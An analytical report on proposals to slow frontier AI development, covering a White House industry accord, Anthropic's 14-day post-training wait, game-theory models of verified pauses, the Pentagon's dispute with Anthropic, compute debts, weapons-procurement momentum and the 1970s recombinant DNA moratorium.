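Instead of a law or an exemption, the administration offered the companies an accord. On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Amodei, Musk, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, and the chief executives of Google, Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, listed the four layers of control that each company training frontier models should have:

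- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- a committee of independent board members that receives the others' reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

None of these controls limits how fast a company may advance. The accord created no legal duties either. Trump called it morally binding and said the companies should police themselves. The companies agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, but that does not permit them to agree on a pace. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and policing yourself. The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over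 regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

As a conditional commitment, the accord lacks a trigger and a penalty. Its outside auditors could still be useful, because if every signatory let them in, a later agreement to slow down would start with some verification in place. Amodei wrote that the accord advocated steps similar to his embedded evaluators, and he welcomed the administration's new hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The hotline helps after something has gone wrong, but neither country can use it to check whether the other is training a forbidden model.

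### The 14-day wait

By late November Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. On 30 November Amodei published a second essay proposing a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI improving itself, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. Under the speed limit, a company that had trained a new frontier model would have to wait before using it for research on more capable successors.

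Anthropic adopted a short version of the wait as an experiment. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model to improve the capabilities of future ones. The delay could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The company had also postponed training its next model, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. In *AI*, a newsletter post about the essay, Parekh (2026) put the postponement at six weeks or more, from November to January, and noted that Amodei wanted the legal waiting period to last 60 to 90 days.

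The mathematician Olle Häggström thought the 14 days absurdly short. In September he had compared AI companies to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He likened Amodei's plan to slowing from 90 km/h to 50 when the driver ought to stop. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) revised the slower speed from 50 km/h to 85. He assumed, which he considered optimistic, that six more generations of Claude models would follow once AI began to improve itself in earnest.

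On that assumption, Anthropic's waits would add up to at most 84 days. Waits of 60 to 90 days would add up to between 360 and 540 days, roughly the extra year Amodei hoped for in September. The actual delay would be shorter in both cases, because researchers could keep working with the previous model while they waited. The proposed law might come close to Amodei's goal, but Anthropic's own version will fall far short unless the company makes its waits much longer.

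Companies kept releasing new models between the two essays. Meta introduced Muse Wonder in October, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, and OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by the end of that month. Nobody had promised to stop releasing models, so none of these releases broke a promise. But apart from Anthropic's postponed training run, the companies whose leaders had called for a slower pace in September showed little outward sign of slowing down by November.

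### How long could a verified pause last?

In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the economist Li Gan uses a mathematical model to study how long a pause could hold between two countries, a leader and a follower six months behind. Gan finds that the agreement becomes harder to sustain every month, even if both countries keep to it, because they keep adding computing power during the pause. A country that cheats in the second year has far more computing power than one that cheats on the first day, so it needs less time to catch up.

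In Gan's main example, computing power doubles every six months. A follower that starts cheating on the first day needs 12 months to reach the leader's frozen position. If the follower complies for two years before cheating, it needs only 5.7 months, even though the visible gap between the countries has not changed. The leader therefore has less and less time to discover the cheating and respond.

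Inspections have to become more intensive to make up for this, and they cost money. Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both comply, 1 if both race and 3.2 if it cheats without being caught in time. If it is caught in time, the other country restarts its own programme and both race. If q is the chance of being caught in time, the average payoff from cheating is q + 3.2(1 − q), or 3.2 − 2.2q. This equals the 2.5 from complying when q is about 32%, so inspectors need at least that chance of catching a cheat in time to remove the incentive to cheat.

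A 32% chance causes greater losses when less time is available. The table shows what each country would get from complying after paying for enough monitoring.

| Months into the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Payoff from complying, after monitoring costs | Payoff from racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 1.64 | 1 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.49 | 1 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.30 | 1 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.04 | 1 |
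| 24 | 5.7 | 0.70 | 1 |

After 18.9 months, the catch-up time drops below 6.9 months, and from then on at least one country would gain more from racing than from complying and paying for inspections. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this limit from 18.9 to 31.8 months, while doubling it means the countries never agree to pause. If the agreement also requires the follower to do as much safety research as the leader, and inspectors can verify this, the limit moves to 25.5 months.

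Gan chose many of the numbers behind these dates rather than measuring them. He says that no evidence guides the values he gives to survival and strategic control, and the monitoring cost is also only illustrative. The six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that the game's payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma and that inspectors never raise a false alarm. When he replaced his chosen risks of disaster with the scenario's much higher ones, the agreement could hold only between months 6.1 and 10.4. The 18.9-month figure is therefore not a forecast of how long a treaty would last.

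The model also counts being overtaken during the pause as a strategic defeat. In the main example, though, a leader that paused for the full three years while the follower cheated would still be first to build AI that outperforms human scientists in every field, because the leader does research much faster after it restarts. If only the final result mattered, the follower would gain little by cheating.

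The shrinking of the response time requires much less, only that the follower's research capacity keeps growing while the countries' AI capabilities stand still. A treaty that also froze the growth of computing power would stop the response time from shrinking, but inspectors would then have to count chips as well as monitor their use. The AI Futures Project, which set out ways to start with domestic rules in *How to pace the US frontier*, has also proposed an international pause from 2035 to 2040. That five-year pause would last more than three times as long as the limit in Gan's main example, so it would need cheaper inspections or tighter limits on chips.

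Gan's results also bear on Bessent's argument. In the main example, the follower initially gets 81% of its progress by learning from the leader, but it has less to learn as it catches up with a leader that has stopped. The leader could therefore halt alone for 12 months before losing its six-month lead. If it continued safety research during that time, the chance of a global catastrophe would fall from 80% to 29%, compared with 27% for a joint 12-month pause. On these numbers, the United States could pause for several months without falling behind.

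But those figures apply only if the first country to reach the most advanced AI can make the other's programme safe. If it can't, a pause by the leader alone leaves the chance of catastrophe at 94%, compared with 99% in an all-out race. The year or two that Amodei hopes to gain through caution at home would then achieve little unless China slowed down too.

### Sincerity and self-interest

Offers to slow down if everyone else does are weak evidence of sincerity. An executive who expects China or the White House to refuse can make one and look responsible without having to slow down. Anthropic was also well placed to benefit from a slowdown when Amodei called for one in September. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that the company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of wanting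 to stop open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic.

The leading companies' wish to stay ahead can't explain all the endorsements. Musk endorsed the essay even though, if the industry is a duopoly of OpenAI and Anthropic, as Sacks described it, a freeze would leave his own company behind. He also had an interest as a supplier of computing power to Anthropic, but Anthropic would presumably need less of it if it trained fewer models.

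The steps companies take without waiting for rivals are better evidence of sincerity. Anthropic has let outside evaluators in, postponed a training run by at least six weeks and accepted a 14-day wait. This suggests some sincerity, since a company that cared only about winning would have little reason to delay its next model while OpenAI was training one. But the steps are small, and investors do not seem to have expected a serious loss from the wait, as Anthropic's share price rose by about 8% in early trading on the day it was announced. Outsiders also can't tell whether the training run would have started late anyway.

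A promise to slow down can have value even if it is self-interested. A company that profits from a slowdown has more reason to keep to it than one that joins out of conscience and loses money. But a leader that calls for a slowdown may lose interest once a rival overtakes it, and Anthropic's February policy tied its willingness to delay partly to being ahead. If Anthropic falls behind and still argues for a slowdown that would keep it there, the case for its sincerity will be much stronger.

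## How purchasing rules and committed money keep programmes going

An organisation that wants to slow down may still have to obey laws, pay suppliers and satisfy investors, and these obligations can keep a programme going after its leaders have turned against it. In 2022 President Joe Biden's administration tried to cancel a nuclear missile that the navy had barely started work on, and Congress responded by ordering the navy to build it.

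That order was a procurement mandate, meaning a law, requirement or contract term that obliges an organisation to buy or supply a technology. AI companies face few such mandates, but they have signed contracts and taken on debts that can have a similar effect.

### How an American weapon becomes hard to stop

A weapon usually starts with a requirement, the armed forces' formal statement of something they need to be able to do. For many years a council of senior officers, the Joint Requirements Oversight Council, reviewed the most important ones. Its approval gave a weapon's supporters an official need to cite. Two admirals who defended the nuclear missile before senators in May 2022 testified that the council had validated the need for it, The Washington Times (2022) reported.

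The Pentagon then sets up a programme with a manager, an office and its own line in the budget. Some people's careers now depend on the programme. The budget line also lets members of Congress see how much the programme receives and add more, which is harder when the money comes from a general research fund.

A military programme hires contractors, who take on workers and subcontractors, often in many congressional districts. Politicians from those districts have a strong reason to keep the work there, and some join the committees that oversee the military. The political scientist James Kurth described an "iron triangle" of congressional committees, military services and contractors in his entry in *Military-Industrial Complex* (2018), a collection of encyclopedia articles.

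Congress can also write a programme into law. Each year since fiscal 2017, its defence authorisation act had barred the air force from deploying fewer than 400 intercontinental missiles. The act for 2026 made this minimum permanent and also barred the air force from keeping fewer than 450 launch sites, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *What's New for Nukes in the New NDAA?*. Opponents of the missile minimum now have to pass a new law to remove it, whereas before they only had to keep the clause out of one year's act.

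Long contracts make stopping expensive. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* sets aside $40.6 billion for new multi-year contracts to build nine types of munitions. If the government ends such a contract early, it normally owes the supplier a cancellation charge. This protection is useful because it encourages the supplier to expand its factories, but it also means that a later government that wants fewer munitions will have to pay to cancel.

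Even when the Pentagon drops a programme, Congress can restore the money. In 2025 the Pentagon tried to cancel the E-7 Wedgetail, a radar aircraft. Insinna (2026) reports in *House appropriators release $1 trillion defense bill for FY27* that a House bill restored its funding a year later. By then, the Pentagon's leaders had signalled that they meant to continue with it.

### The follow-on imperative

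In the early 1970s Kurth proposed that the government sometimes buys weapons to keep factories busy. Under his "follow-on imperative", a production line nearing the end of one large military contract gets another, usually for a similar weapon. He also described a "bail-out imperative", where the government gives work to a weapons maker in financial trouble.

Kurth (1984), in *Why We Buy The Weapons We Do*, tested these ideas against explanations based on military strategy, bureaucratic rivalry and electoral politics, using the main weapons decisions of the Kennedy, Johnson and Nixon administrations. One of his cases was the General Dynamics plant in Fort Worth, Texas. It finished building the B-58 bomber in 1962, and that November the Pentagon chose the company to build the F-111, although the military's evaluators had preferred Boeing's design. Similarly, Lockheed built the Polaris missile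 for the navy's submarines, then Poseidon, and then Trident.

The timing of these contracts is weak evidence by itself. A company that has just built one submarine missile may be the best qualified to build the next, and the navy needs to replace old missiles whether or not a factory is short of work. The F-111 is better evidence because the evaluators preferred another company's design. Even there, the theory is better at explaining who got the contract than why the government wanted the aircraft.

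Kurth recognised some of these limits. He found that his theory did not easily explain the decision to put several independently aimed warheads on one missile, and that strategic and bureaucratic reasons seemed more plausible. He concluded that no single theory could account for weapons buying.

Some companies also failed to get a follow-on contract. According to *The Jetmakers*, a history of the aerospace industry, Fairchild repeatedly tried to sell the air force a successor to its C-82 and C-119 transport planes. It won only a contract to build another company's design, and Lockheed's C-130 then took over Fairchild's market.

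After the Cold War, the Pentagon openly gave up on keeping every large supplier in business. According to War on the Rocks, William Perry, who soon became defense secretary, warned executives at a dinner in 1993 that there would not be enough work for all of them. Dozens of companies merged. In an encyclopedia entry written around the end of that decade, Kurth judged the follow-on system less evident than before, partly because the government had let the aircraft maker Grumman go out of business. The imperative therefore seems to have depended on Cold War budgets, which were large enough to pay for it.

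### The missile that Congress would not let go

The navy carried nuclear cruise missiles on its ships and submarines from the mid-1980s until President George H. W. Bush withdrew them in 1991. It retired the last of them by 2013. In 2018 the first Trump administration proposed a new one, the nuclear sea-launched cruise missile. It was meant to give presidents a less destructive option than most nuclear weapons and to deter Russia from using its own smaller nuclear weapons.

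Opponents of the sea-based nuclear cruise missile tried to stop it early. In June 2021 senators learned of a memo by the acting navy secretary that would have ended its funding. General Mark Milley, the country's most senior military officer, told them that nobody had consulted him, according to UPI's *Pentagon leaders, senators surprised by plan to cut sea-based nuclear cruise missiles* (2021). The following March the Biden administration decided to cancel the missile, arguing that a low-yield warhead already in service on submarines made it unnecessary. The navy added that the missile would cost too much and arrive too late.

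Several senior officers disagreed in public. Admiral Charles Richard, who commanded American nuclear forces, wrote to lawmakers that the war in Ukraine and China's nuclear build-up had convinced him there was "a deterrence and assurance gap", Marine Corps Times (2022) reported. Milley and his deputy, Admiral Christopher Grady, also wanted to continue the programme, according to Breaking Defense's *Grady 'aligned' with Milley on embattled low-yield nuke program* (2022), and so did the commander of American forces in Europe. Milley testified that he had plenty of chances to give his advice and rejected the suggestion that the White House had simply ignored it, Breaking Defense reported.

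Admiral Michael Gilday, the officer in charge of the navy, was more doubtful. He had served on a ship that could carry nuclear weapons and told Congress that the mission took a great deal of training and attention. Seapower's *CNO* reported that he was not yet convinced the missile was worth $31 billion, but wanted to spend a little on research to keep the industry "warm". Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin thought the missile's cost far outweighed the small capability it would add.

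Congress paid for the missile anyway. The table uses the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear-Armed Sea-Launched Cruise Missile (SLCM-N)* (2025) for the earlier years and excludes separate funding for the warhead.

| Fiscal year | Administration's request for the missile | What Congress did |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Nothing | Provided $25 million |
| 2024 | Nothing | Provided $130 million |
| 2025 | Nothing | Authorised $252 million |
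| 2026 | Nothing in the regular budget | Provided $2 billion in a separate budget law, and authorised another $210 million |
| 2027 | Nothing | A Senate committee's bill would add $250 million |

The defence authorisation act for 2024 turned this support into a mandate, requiring the Pentagon to set up a major acquisition programme and have the missile ready for service by 30 September 2034. The next year's act required the navy to give the missile its own budget line and withheld some funds until the navy secretary certified that a programme office existed. Congress was now requiring by law the offices and budget lines that usually give a programme momentum.

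In 2023 the administration said that the president "strongly opposes" the missile. By June 2024 it had stopped objecting, and an official told Liang that it would comply with the law (*U.S. Starts Work on Nuclear-Capable Missile*, 2024). The mandate had left the administration no choice, which is enough to explain the change without any new evidence about the missile's value.

Momentum from contracts and jobs can't explain why the missile survived in 2022. The administration had asked for only $5.2 million for it the year before, so there was no production line to protect. It more likely survived because enough members of Congress agreed with Richard and Milley, especially after Russia invaded Ukraine. Congress has the constitutional power to decide what the government buys, so this was a disagreement among people entitled to take part in the decision. Nobody seems to have asked the engineers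 who would build the missile what they thought.

Contracts and jobs may matter more to the missile's future. In *FY 2027 Budget Request for Nuclear Forces and Atomic Energy Defense Activities* (April 2026), Vice Admiral Johnny Wolfe, whose office runs the programme, testified that it had passed its first formal milestone the previous December, four months early. He said his office had hired new staff and was paying four companies to design competing missiles. Congress now wanted a limited number of missiles by September 2032. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's comparison of the bills, the Senate had originally proposed moving the full deadline forward to that year.

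By 2026 some members of Congress wanted to spend faster than the navy did. The second Trump administration supported the missile but left it out of its 2027 budget request. The acting navy secretary, Hung Cao, said Wolfe thought the roughly $2 billion already provided was the right amount for now. Senator Deb Fischer objected that a future Congress might be late in providing more, according to Exchange Monitor's *Fischer criticizes lack of SLCM-N funding, discourages reconciliation process* (2026). In November a Senate committee added $250 million.

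### Technological momentum and its critics

The historian Thomas Hughes used the term "technological momentum" to explain why large technologies become harder to redirect as they age. He argued that an electricity network, for example, includes the companies that own the generators and wires, the laws that regulate them and the universities that train engineers to run them. People can shape such a system fairly easily when it is young, but it gains momentum as more people and equipment come to depend on its continuing in the same direction.

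In a 1969 study, Hughes traced this process in the German chemical industry. Before the First World War, BASF learned to make ammonia by combining hydrogen and nitrogen under high pressure. After the war it had skilled engineers and huge plants but less demand for explosives, so it used the same methods to make methanol and then, as part of the conglomerate IG Farben, petrol from coal. Cheap oil made the petrol unprofitable. In 1933 IG Farben accepted a guaranteed price and market from the new Nazi government, and Hughes thought its earlier investment had helped draw it into working with the regime. The aircraft factories Kurth described were in a similar position, since they needed another product to keep their workers and machines in use.

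Hughes thought change was still possible despite momentum. He pointed out that American carmakers switched to smaller and cleaner cars after 1970 under the combined pressure of expensive petrol, foreign competition and new environmental laws.

In *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a history of missile guidance, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie argued that guidance became more accurate because particular institutions wanted it to and kept paying for improvements, rather than because the technology naturally developed that way. Early American intercontinental missiles typically missed their targets by more than a mile, and by the 1980s the best missed by about 100 metres. The air force wanted to destroy Soviet missile silos, which required great accuracy. The navy put less emphasis on accuracy because it at first planned mainly to threaten cities, which required less of it.

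His best evidence comes from airlines, which used the same basic technology as missiles. Once their navigation systems drifted by only about one nautical mile per hour of flight, airlines had little reason to pay for more accuracy. They bought cheaper and more reliable instruments instead, so accuracy levelled off in civilian aircraft while it kept improving in missiles. If the technology itself had driven the improvement, accuracy should have kept improving in both.

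MacKenzie also thought that expectations of progress could be self-fulfilling. Engineers worked on more accurate instruments because they expected the military to buy them, and officials paid because they expected accuracy to keep improving. Either group could have broken the cycle by losing faith in it.

Wolfe's 2026 testimony supports MacKenzie's view that a technology needs constant upkeep. Wolfe warned that the navy relied on small teams of specialists for its missile guidance instruments, and that these suppliers needed steady orders to survive. The navy had not delivered a complete aeroshell, the casing that protects a warhead as it re-enters the atmosphere, since the 1980s, and only a small group of experts still knew how to make one. Wolfe was asking for money, so he had a reason to emphasise the danger. But if skills disappear when orders stop, a weapons programme keeps its momentum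 only while someone keeps paying for it.

Even so, stopping isn't easy. The air force kept paying for accuracy for decades because its strategy required it. Anyone who wanted to stop the improvement would have had to change the strategy or defeat the air force in Congress.

### Sunk costs and real commitments

Money that has been spent and cannot be recovered is a sunk cost. It should not affect whether a programme continues, although people often defend programmes by saying how much they have already cost. Suppose a company has spent $30 billion on a data centre that needs another $10 billion and would be worthless unfinished. If the completed centre will earn $15 billion, the company should finish it and gain $5 billion. If demand falls and the centre will earn only $8 billion, the company should stop, because finishing would lose another $2 billion.

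Past spending can make it sensible to finish a project that was a mistake to begin. Nobody should start a project that will cost $40 billion and earn $15 billion, but once $30 billion has been spent, spending the last $10 billion to earn $15 billion is worthwhile. The case for continuing a programme is therefore stronger near completion than at the start, even if nobody falls for the sunk cost fallacy.

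A commitment is different because it changes how much the company would lose by stopping. If the company had promised to pay its builder $6 billion for cancelling, then in the bad case it would lose $6 billion by stopping and only $2 billion by finishing, so it should finish a data centre it no longer wants. The cancellation payment is not a loss for society as a whole, though, because the builder receives it. A government that wanted the project to stop could pay the company $4 billion to cancel, which would make cancelling no more expensive for the company than finishing.

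How a programme can be stopped therefore depends on what keeps it going. If people are attached to sunk costs, better reasoning should be enough. Ending a contract or a debt requires someone to pay, and ending a mandate like the one for the cruise missile requires a new law.

### The Pentagon's terms for AI companies

A large buyer can also use contracts to control what a supplier does. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic later asked for assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but the Pentagon wanted to use them for all lawful purposes.

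The negotiations failed. In February 2026 President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of endangering national security, and the Pentagon designated it a supply chain risk, a label for suppliers whose products might make military systems unsafe. The label barred defence contractors from using Claude in Pentagon work, so Anthropic stood to lose much more than its own contract.

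Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two different legal powers. Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*, reported that in August a federal judge in California found one designation to be unlawful retaliation against the company for criticising the Pentagon's views on AI.

On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to block uses the Pentagon considered authorised. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the ruling let the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defence work. Anthropic said it was considering further appeals.

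The dispute was about how the military could use AI, and Anthropic had not offered to develop it more slowly. But the appeals court's reasoning could worry a company that wanted to slow down. If the Pentagon may exclude a supplier because it fears the supplier will restrict a model, it might also try to exclude a supplier that holds back a better model for safety reasons. No court has decided such a case, and a delay that affected every customer equally would look less like interference with military work.

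The Pentagon also had less power over Anthropic than over a traditional weapons maker. Kurth noted that several of the big Cold War aerospace companies depended completely on military contracts. Anthropic could lose a $200 million contract and still expect investors to value it at nearly $2 trillion. It kept its restrictions, and its business survived.

### "We Will Not Be Divided"

The Pentagon was negotiating with Google and OpenAI at the same time. Employees of both companies published an open letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, asking their leaders to "put aside their differences and stand together" and refuse to let the military use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic* reported that about half of the early signers gave their names.

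The letter's signers treated the negotiations as something like the assurance game, in which each company will hold out if it trusts the other to do so. They wrote that the government was "trying to divide each company with fear that the other will give in". A joint public letter could have helped by showing each company that its rival's staff also wanted to refuse.

The letter had more than 200 signatures on 27 February, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). A day later it had 573 from Google and 93 from OpenAI, according to WrittenlyHub's *600+ Google and OpenAI Employees Just Signed a Joint Letter*. Fortune (2026) put the total at nearly 900 by 10 March, and TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits* later put it at nearly 1,000. The Decoder reported that more than 100 of Google's AI staff wrote separately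 to the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean. A coalition of unions and other groups representing workers at Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft made a similar appeal.

Far more Google employees signed this letter than signed *Pacing the Frontier* five months later, which had 191 Google signatures by the day of publication. The opposite was true at OpenAI, where 93 employees signed in February and 330 in July. Practitioners who object to a particular use of their technology are therefore not always the ones who want to slow it down. OpenAI's management also supported the July statement, whereas the February letter asked it to turn down a customer.

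The companies did not keep to a common position after the letter. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon almost immediately. Altman said that the agreement prohibited domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force, so the company could argue that it had respected the letter's main demands. Caitlin Kalinowski, who had led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, resigned over the controversy. In April Google accepted terms that allowed any lawful government purpose. As with Project Maven, the Pentagon could find other suppliers when one refused.

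The letter may have had smaller effects. Employees of the two companies also filed a court brief supporting Anthropic, and public pressure may have helped OpenAI negotiate some limits. Nobody outside the negotiations can tell what terms the companies would have accepted without it.

### The money behind AI

The leading AI companies' obligations to investors and suppliers of computing power are far larger than any military contract. In 2025 OpenAI agreed to buy about $300 billion of computing from Oracle over roughly five years, $250 billion from Microsoft, and $38 billion from Amazon over seven years. That November Altman put OpenAI's total commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years, when its revenue was running at around $20 billion a year. The same month, Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft.

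The companies that own data centres were spending on a similar scale. At the start of 2026, Amazon planned to invest about $200 billion during the year, Alphabet $175 billion to $185 billion, and Meta $115 billion to $135 billion. Together they planned to spend at least $490 billion, much of it on data centres and chips.

Such contracts discourage a pause. Spread evenly, OpenAI's five-year, $300 billion contract with Oracle comes to $5 billion a month. If OpenAI stopped improving its products for six months, it would still owe Oracle $30 billion for that period. At its 2025 revenue, it could not have paid a third of that from sales. The contract therefore made sense only if revenue grew very fast, and the most obvious way to achieve that is to build better models.

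Debt spreads the pressure to other organisations. Oracle sold $18 billion of bonds in September 2025 to help fund its expansion, and it needs customers such as OpenAI to keep paying so that it can repay its lenders. Meta arranged $27 billion of outside financing for a data centre in Louisiana. It will rent the finished buildings and can leave after four years, but it has promised investors some compensation if it leaves and the property has lost value.

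These commitments are less binding than the headline figures suggest. By February 2026 OpenAI was reportedly telling investors to expect about $600 billion of spending on computing by 2030. This figure and the $1.4 trillion cover different periods, but the difference suggests that part of the $1.4 trillion was a plan the company could still change. Suppliers can also agree to renegotiate, particularly if the customer couldn't pay otherwise.

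A pause in training also wouldn't leave the data centres idle. Companies use much of their computing power to run existing models for customers, and they could use the rest for safety research. The contracts are therefore a bigger obstacle to a ban on using AI than to a slowdown in developing it. But investors have paid for future growth. If they expected models to stop improving for several years, they would probably lend less and pay less for shares, even if sales held up.

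MacKenzie's argument about expectations applies here too. Investors pay for larger data centres because they expect more computing power to produce better models, and models keep improving partly because investors pay. The trend could end if investors lost confidence, whatever researchers wanted. But that slowdown would be uncontrolled, and a company short of money might cut its safety research first.

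Selling shares to the public adds to the pressure, because executives can see each day what investors think a decision will cost. Anthropic was still preparing for its listing in September 2026, and its shares were trading by the end of November. Altman's decision to keep OpenAI private in 2026 so it could concentrate on safety work suggests he expected public shareholders to be less patient.

The early evidence from Anthropic doesn't support this, since its shares rose on the day it announced its 14-day wait. Investors may have thought the wait too short to matter. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose, so they have some legal protection if they put safety ahead of profit. A year's delay would be a much better test of both the shareholders and the directors.

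### Programmes that ended anyway

If money and jobs keep programmes going, we should expect the government to rarely cancel a programme that has cost tens of billions of dollars and has suppliers in most states. Frequent cancellations would count against the theory, and so would evidence that most surviving programmes continued simply because the military still needed them.

The F-22 fighter programme ended despite heavy spending. By 2009 it had cost more than $60 billion, and the aircraft's maker, Lockheed Martin, said it had suppliers in 44 states. On 6 April that year the Pentagon announced that it would stop buying the aircraft, although the air force had wanted hundreds more. Supporters in Congress tried to pay for another seven, but President Barack Obama threatened to veto the bill, and in July the Senate voted 58 to 40 to remove the money. Production ended after 187 operational aircraft.

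The jobs in those 44 states were therefore not enough to save the F-22 once the president and the defense secretary were willing to fight to end its production. The case still fits the follow-on imperative fairly well, because Lockheed Martin was already building the newer F-35. The prospect of work on that fighter probably made the decision easier for the company's workers and their politicians to accept.

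The same announcement called for an end to the C-17 transport plane and a planned new bomber, as the Mitchell Institute (2022) recounts. Congress bought ten more C-17s than the Pentagon had requested for the next year. The air force later started another bomber programme, which became the B-21. Of the three decisions, only the one on the F-22 worked as the Pentagon had intended.

US presidents have occasionally given up a whole class of weapon, as Richard Nixon did with biological weapons in 1969. In AI, the strongest evidence against the theory would be a company cutting back its training for a year or more while still paying for the computing power it had ordered. Anthropic postponed one training run by at least six weeks, but that delay is too short to settle the question.

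## Why some moratoria in biology took hold

Biologists publicly agreed to stop promising experiments in 1974 and again in 2012, and as far as anyone knows they kept their word both times. Governments have also cut off funding for dangerous research and renounced biological weapons, with more mixed results. Ambition, curiosity and competition between laboratories drove much of this work, so these cases can help show when a pause is possible.

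The cases differ in who imposes the moratorium and whom it binds. Scientists who declare a moratorium bind only themselves and hope that colleagues will follow. A funder can bind anyone who wants its money. A state can bind everyone in its territory, including its own army, but not other states.

### Recombinant DNA, 1971 to 1982

In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus causes tumours in hamsters. Another biologist warned Berg that the bacteria might escape and carry the virus's genes into people, and Berg put the experiment off. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) traces a first conference on such hazards, held in 1973, to Mertz's plan.

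That year Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and another of Berg's students, John Morrow, put frog DNA into bacteria, which copied it. This was recombinant DNA, which joins pieces from different organisms. The technique looked like a cheap way to study almost any gene. Researchers discussed the risks at a conference that June, and a large majority voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to look into them. A vote to tell the public passed by only 48 votes to 42.

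In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asking scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment until an international meeting had considered the hazards. According to *Trust in Science*, one kind involved self-copying DNA with genes for antibiotic resistance or bacterial toxins, and the other joined self-copying DNA to DNA from animal viruses. Cohen and Boyer both signed, although they had helped invent the technique and had much to gain from continuing. Other laboratories wanted the ring of DNA that Cohen used to carry genes into bacteria, and he made them promise not to use it for the experiments that worried him.

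Many scientists protested the moratorium, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes it as "universally observed". Nobody inspected laboratories, so this can only mean that no violation is known. But a secret experiment would have had little point, because biologists build their careers on publications, and a paper would have revealed the violation.

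About 150 scientists attended the promised meeting in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. They argued for three days. On the last evening, lawyers warned them that a laboratory could face ruinous lawsuits if its bacteria made people ill. The next morning almost everyone voted to replace the moratorium with safety rules. Riskier experiments would need more secure laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory, and scientists would keep postponing the most dangerous experiments.

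The moratorium had lasted seven months. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned the Asilomar principles into detailed guidelines for all the researchers it funded. Some researchers had to wait longer, because a colleague in Alabama took more than a year to make a suitably weakened strain of *E. coli*.

Evidence then accumulated that the danger was smaller than people had feared. In one test, NIH scientists put the DNA of a mouse virus into *E. coli* and gave the bacteria to mice. These mice were far less likely to become infected than mice given the virus itself. Between 1978 and 1982 NIH relaxed its guidelines until most experiments needed no prior approval. It never abolished the guidelines. In August 2026 it proposed a replacement that would cover all biological hazards while cutting paperwork for low-risk work (NIH, *Request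 for Comment*, 2026).

Compliance weakened once there was money to be made. The *Summary statement of the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA molecules* (1975) stated that the techniques did not yet have a practical application. Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech the following year, and several teams were soon racing to make insulin in bacteria. In early 1977 a team in San Francisco cloned the rat insulin gene with a DNA carrier that NIH had not yet certified. The researchers destroyed the clones and repeated the work with a certified carrier, but the public learned of the breach only months later. A Harvard team that wanted to use the human gene obeyed the rules by going to a high-security laboratory in England, where the experiment failed. Genentech won the race with chemically made DNA, which faced looser restrictions.

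### What critics say about Asilomar

Asilomar's organisers left biological weapons and human genetic engineering off the agenda. Both already worried the public. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* describes how widely American newspapers and magazines discussed human genetic engineering in the early 1970s, often in terms that scientists disliked. Critics say the organisers reduced a debate about what biologists should do to a technical one about how to do it without accidents.

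Defenders reply that 150 people could not have settled all these questions in under four days, and that a narrow agenda made agreement possible. They add that states were dealing with weapons separately. The Biological Weapons Convention came into force one month after the conference (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025, *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*). This second reply looked stronger in 1975 than it does now, because the Soviet Union was by then secretly planning to use genetic engineering to make new weapons. Safety rules for laboratory accidents did nothing to prevent this.

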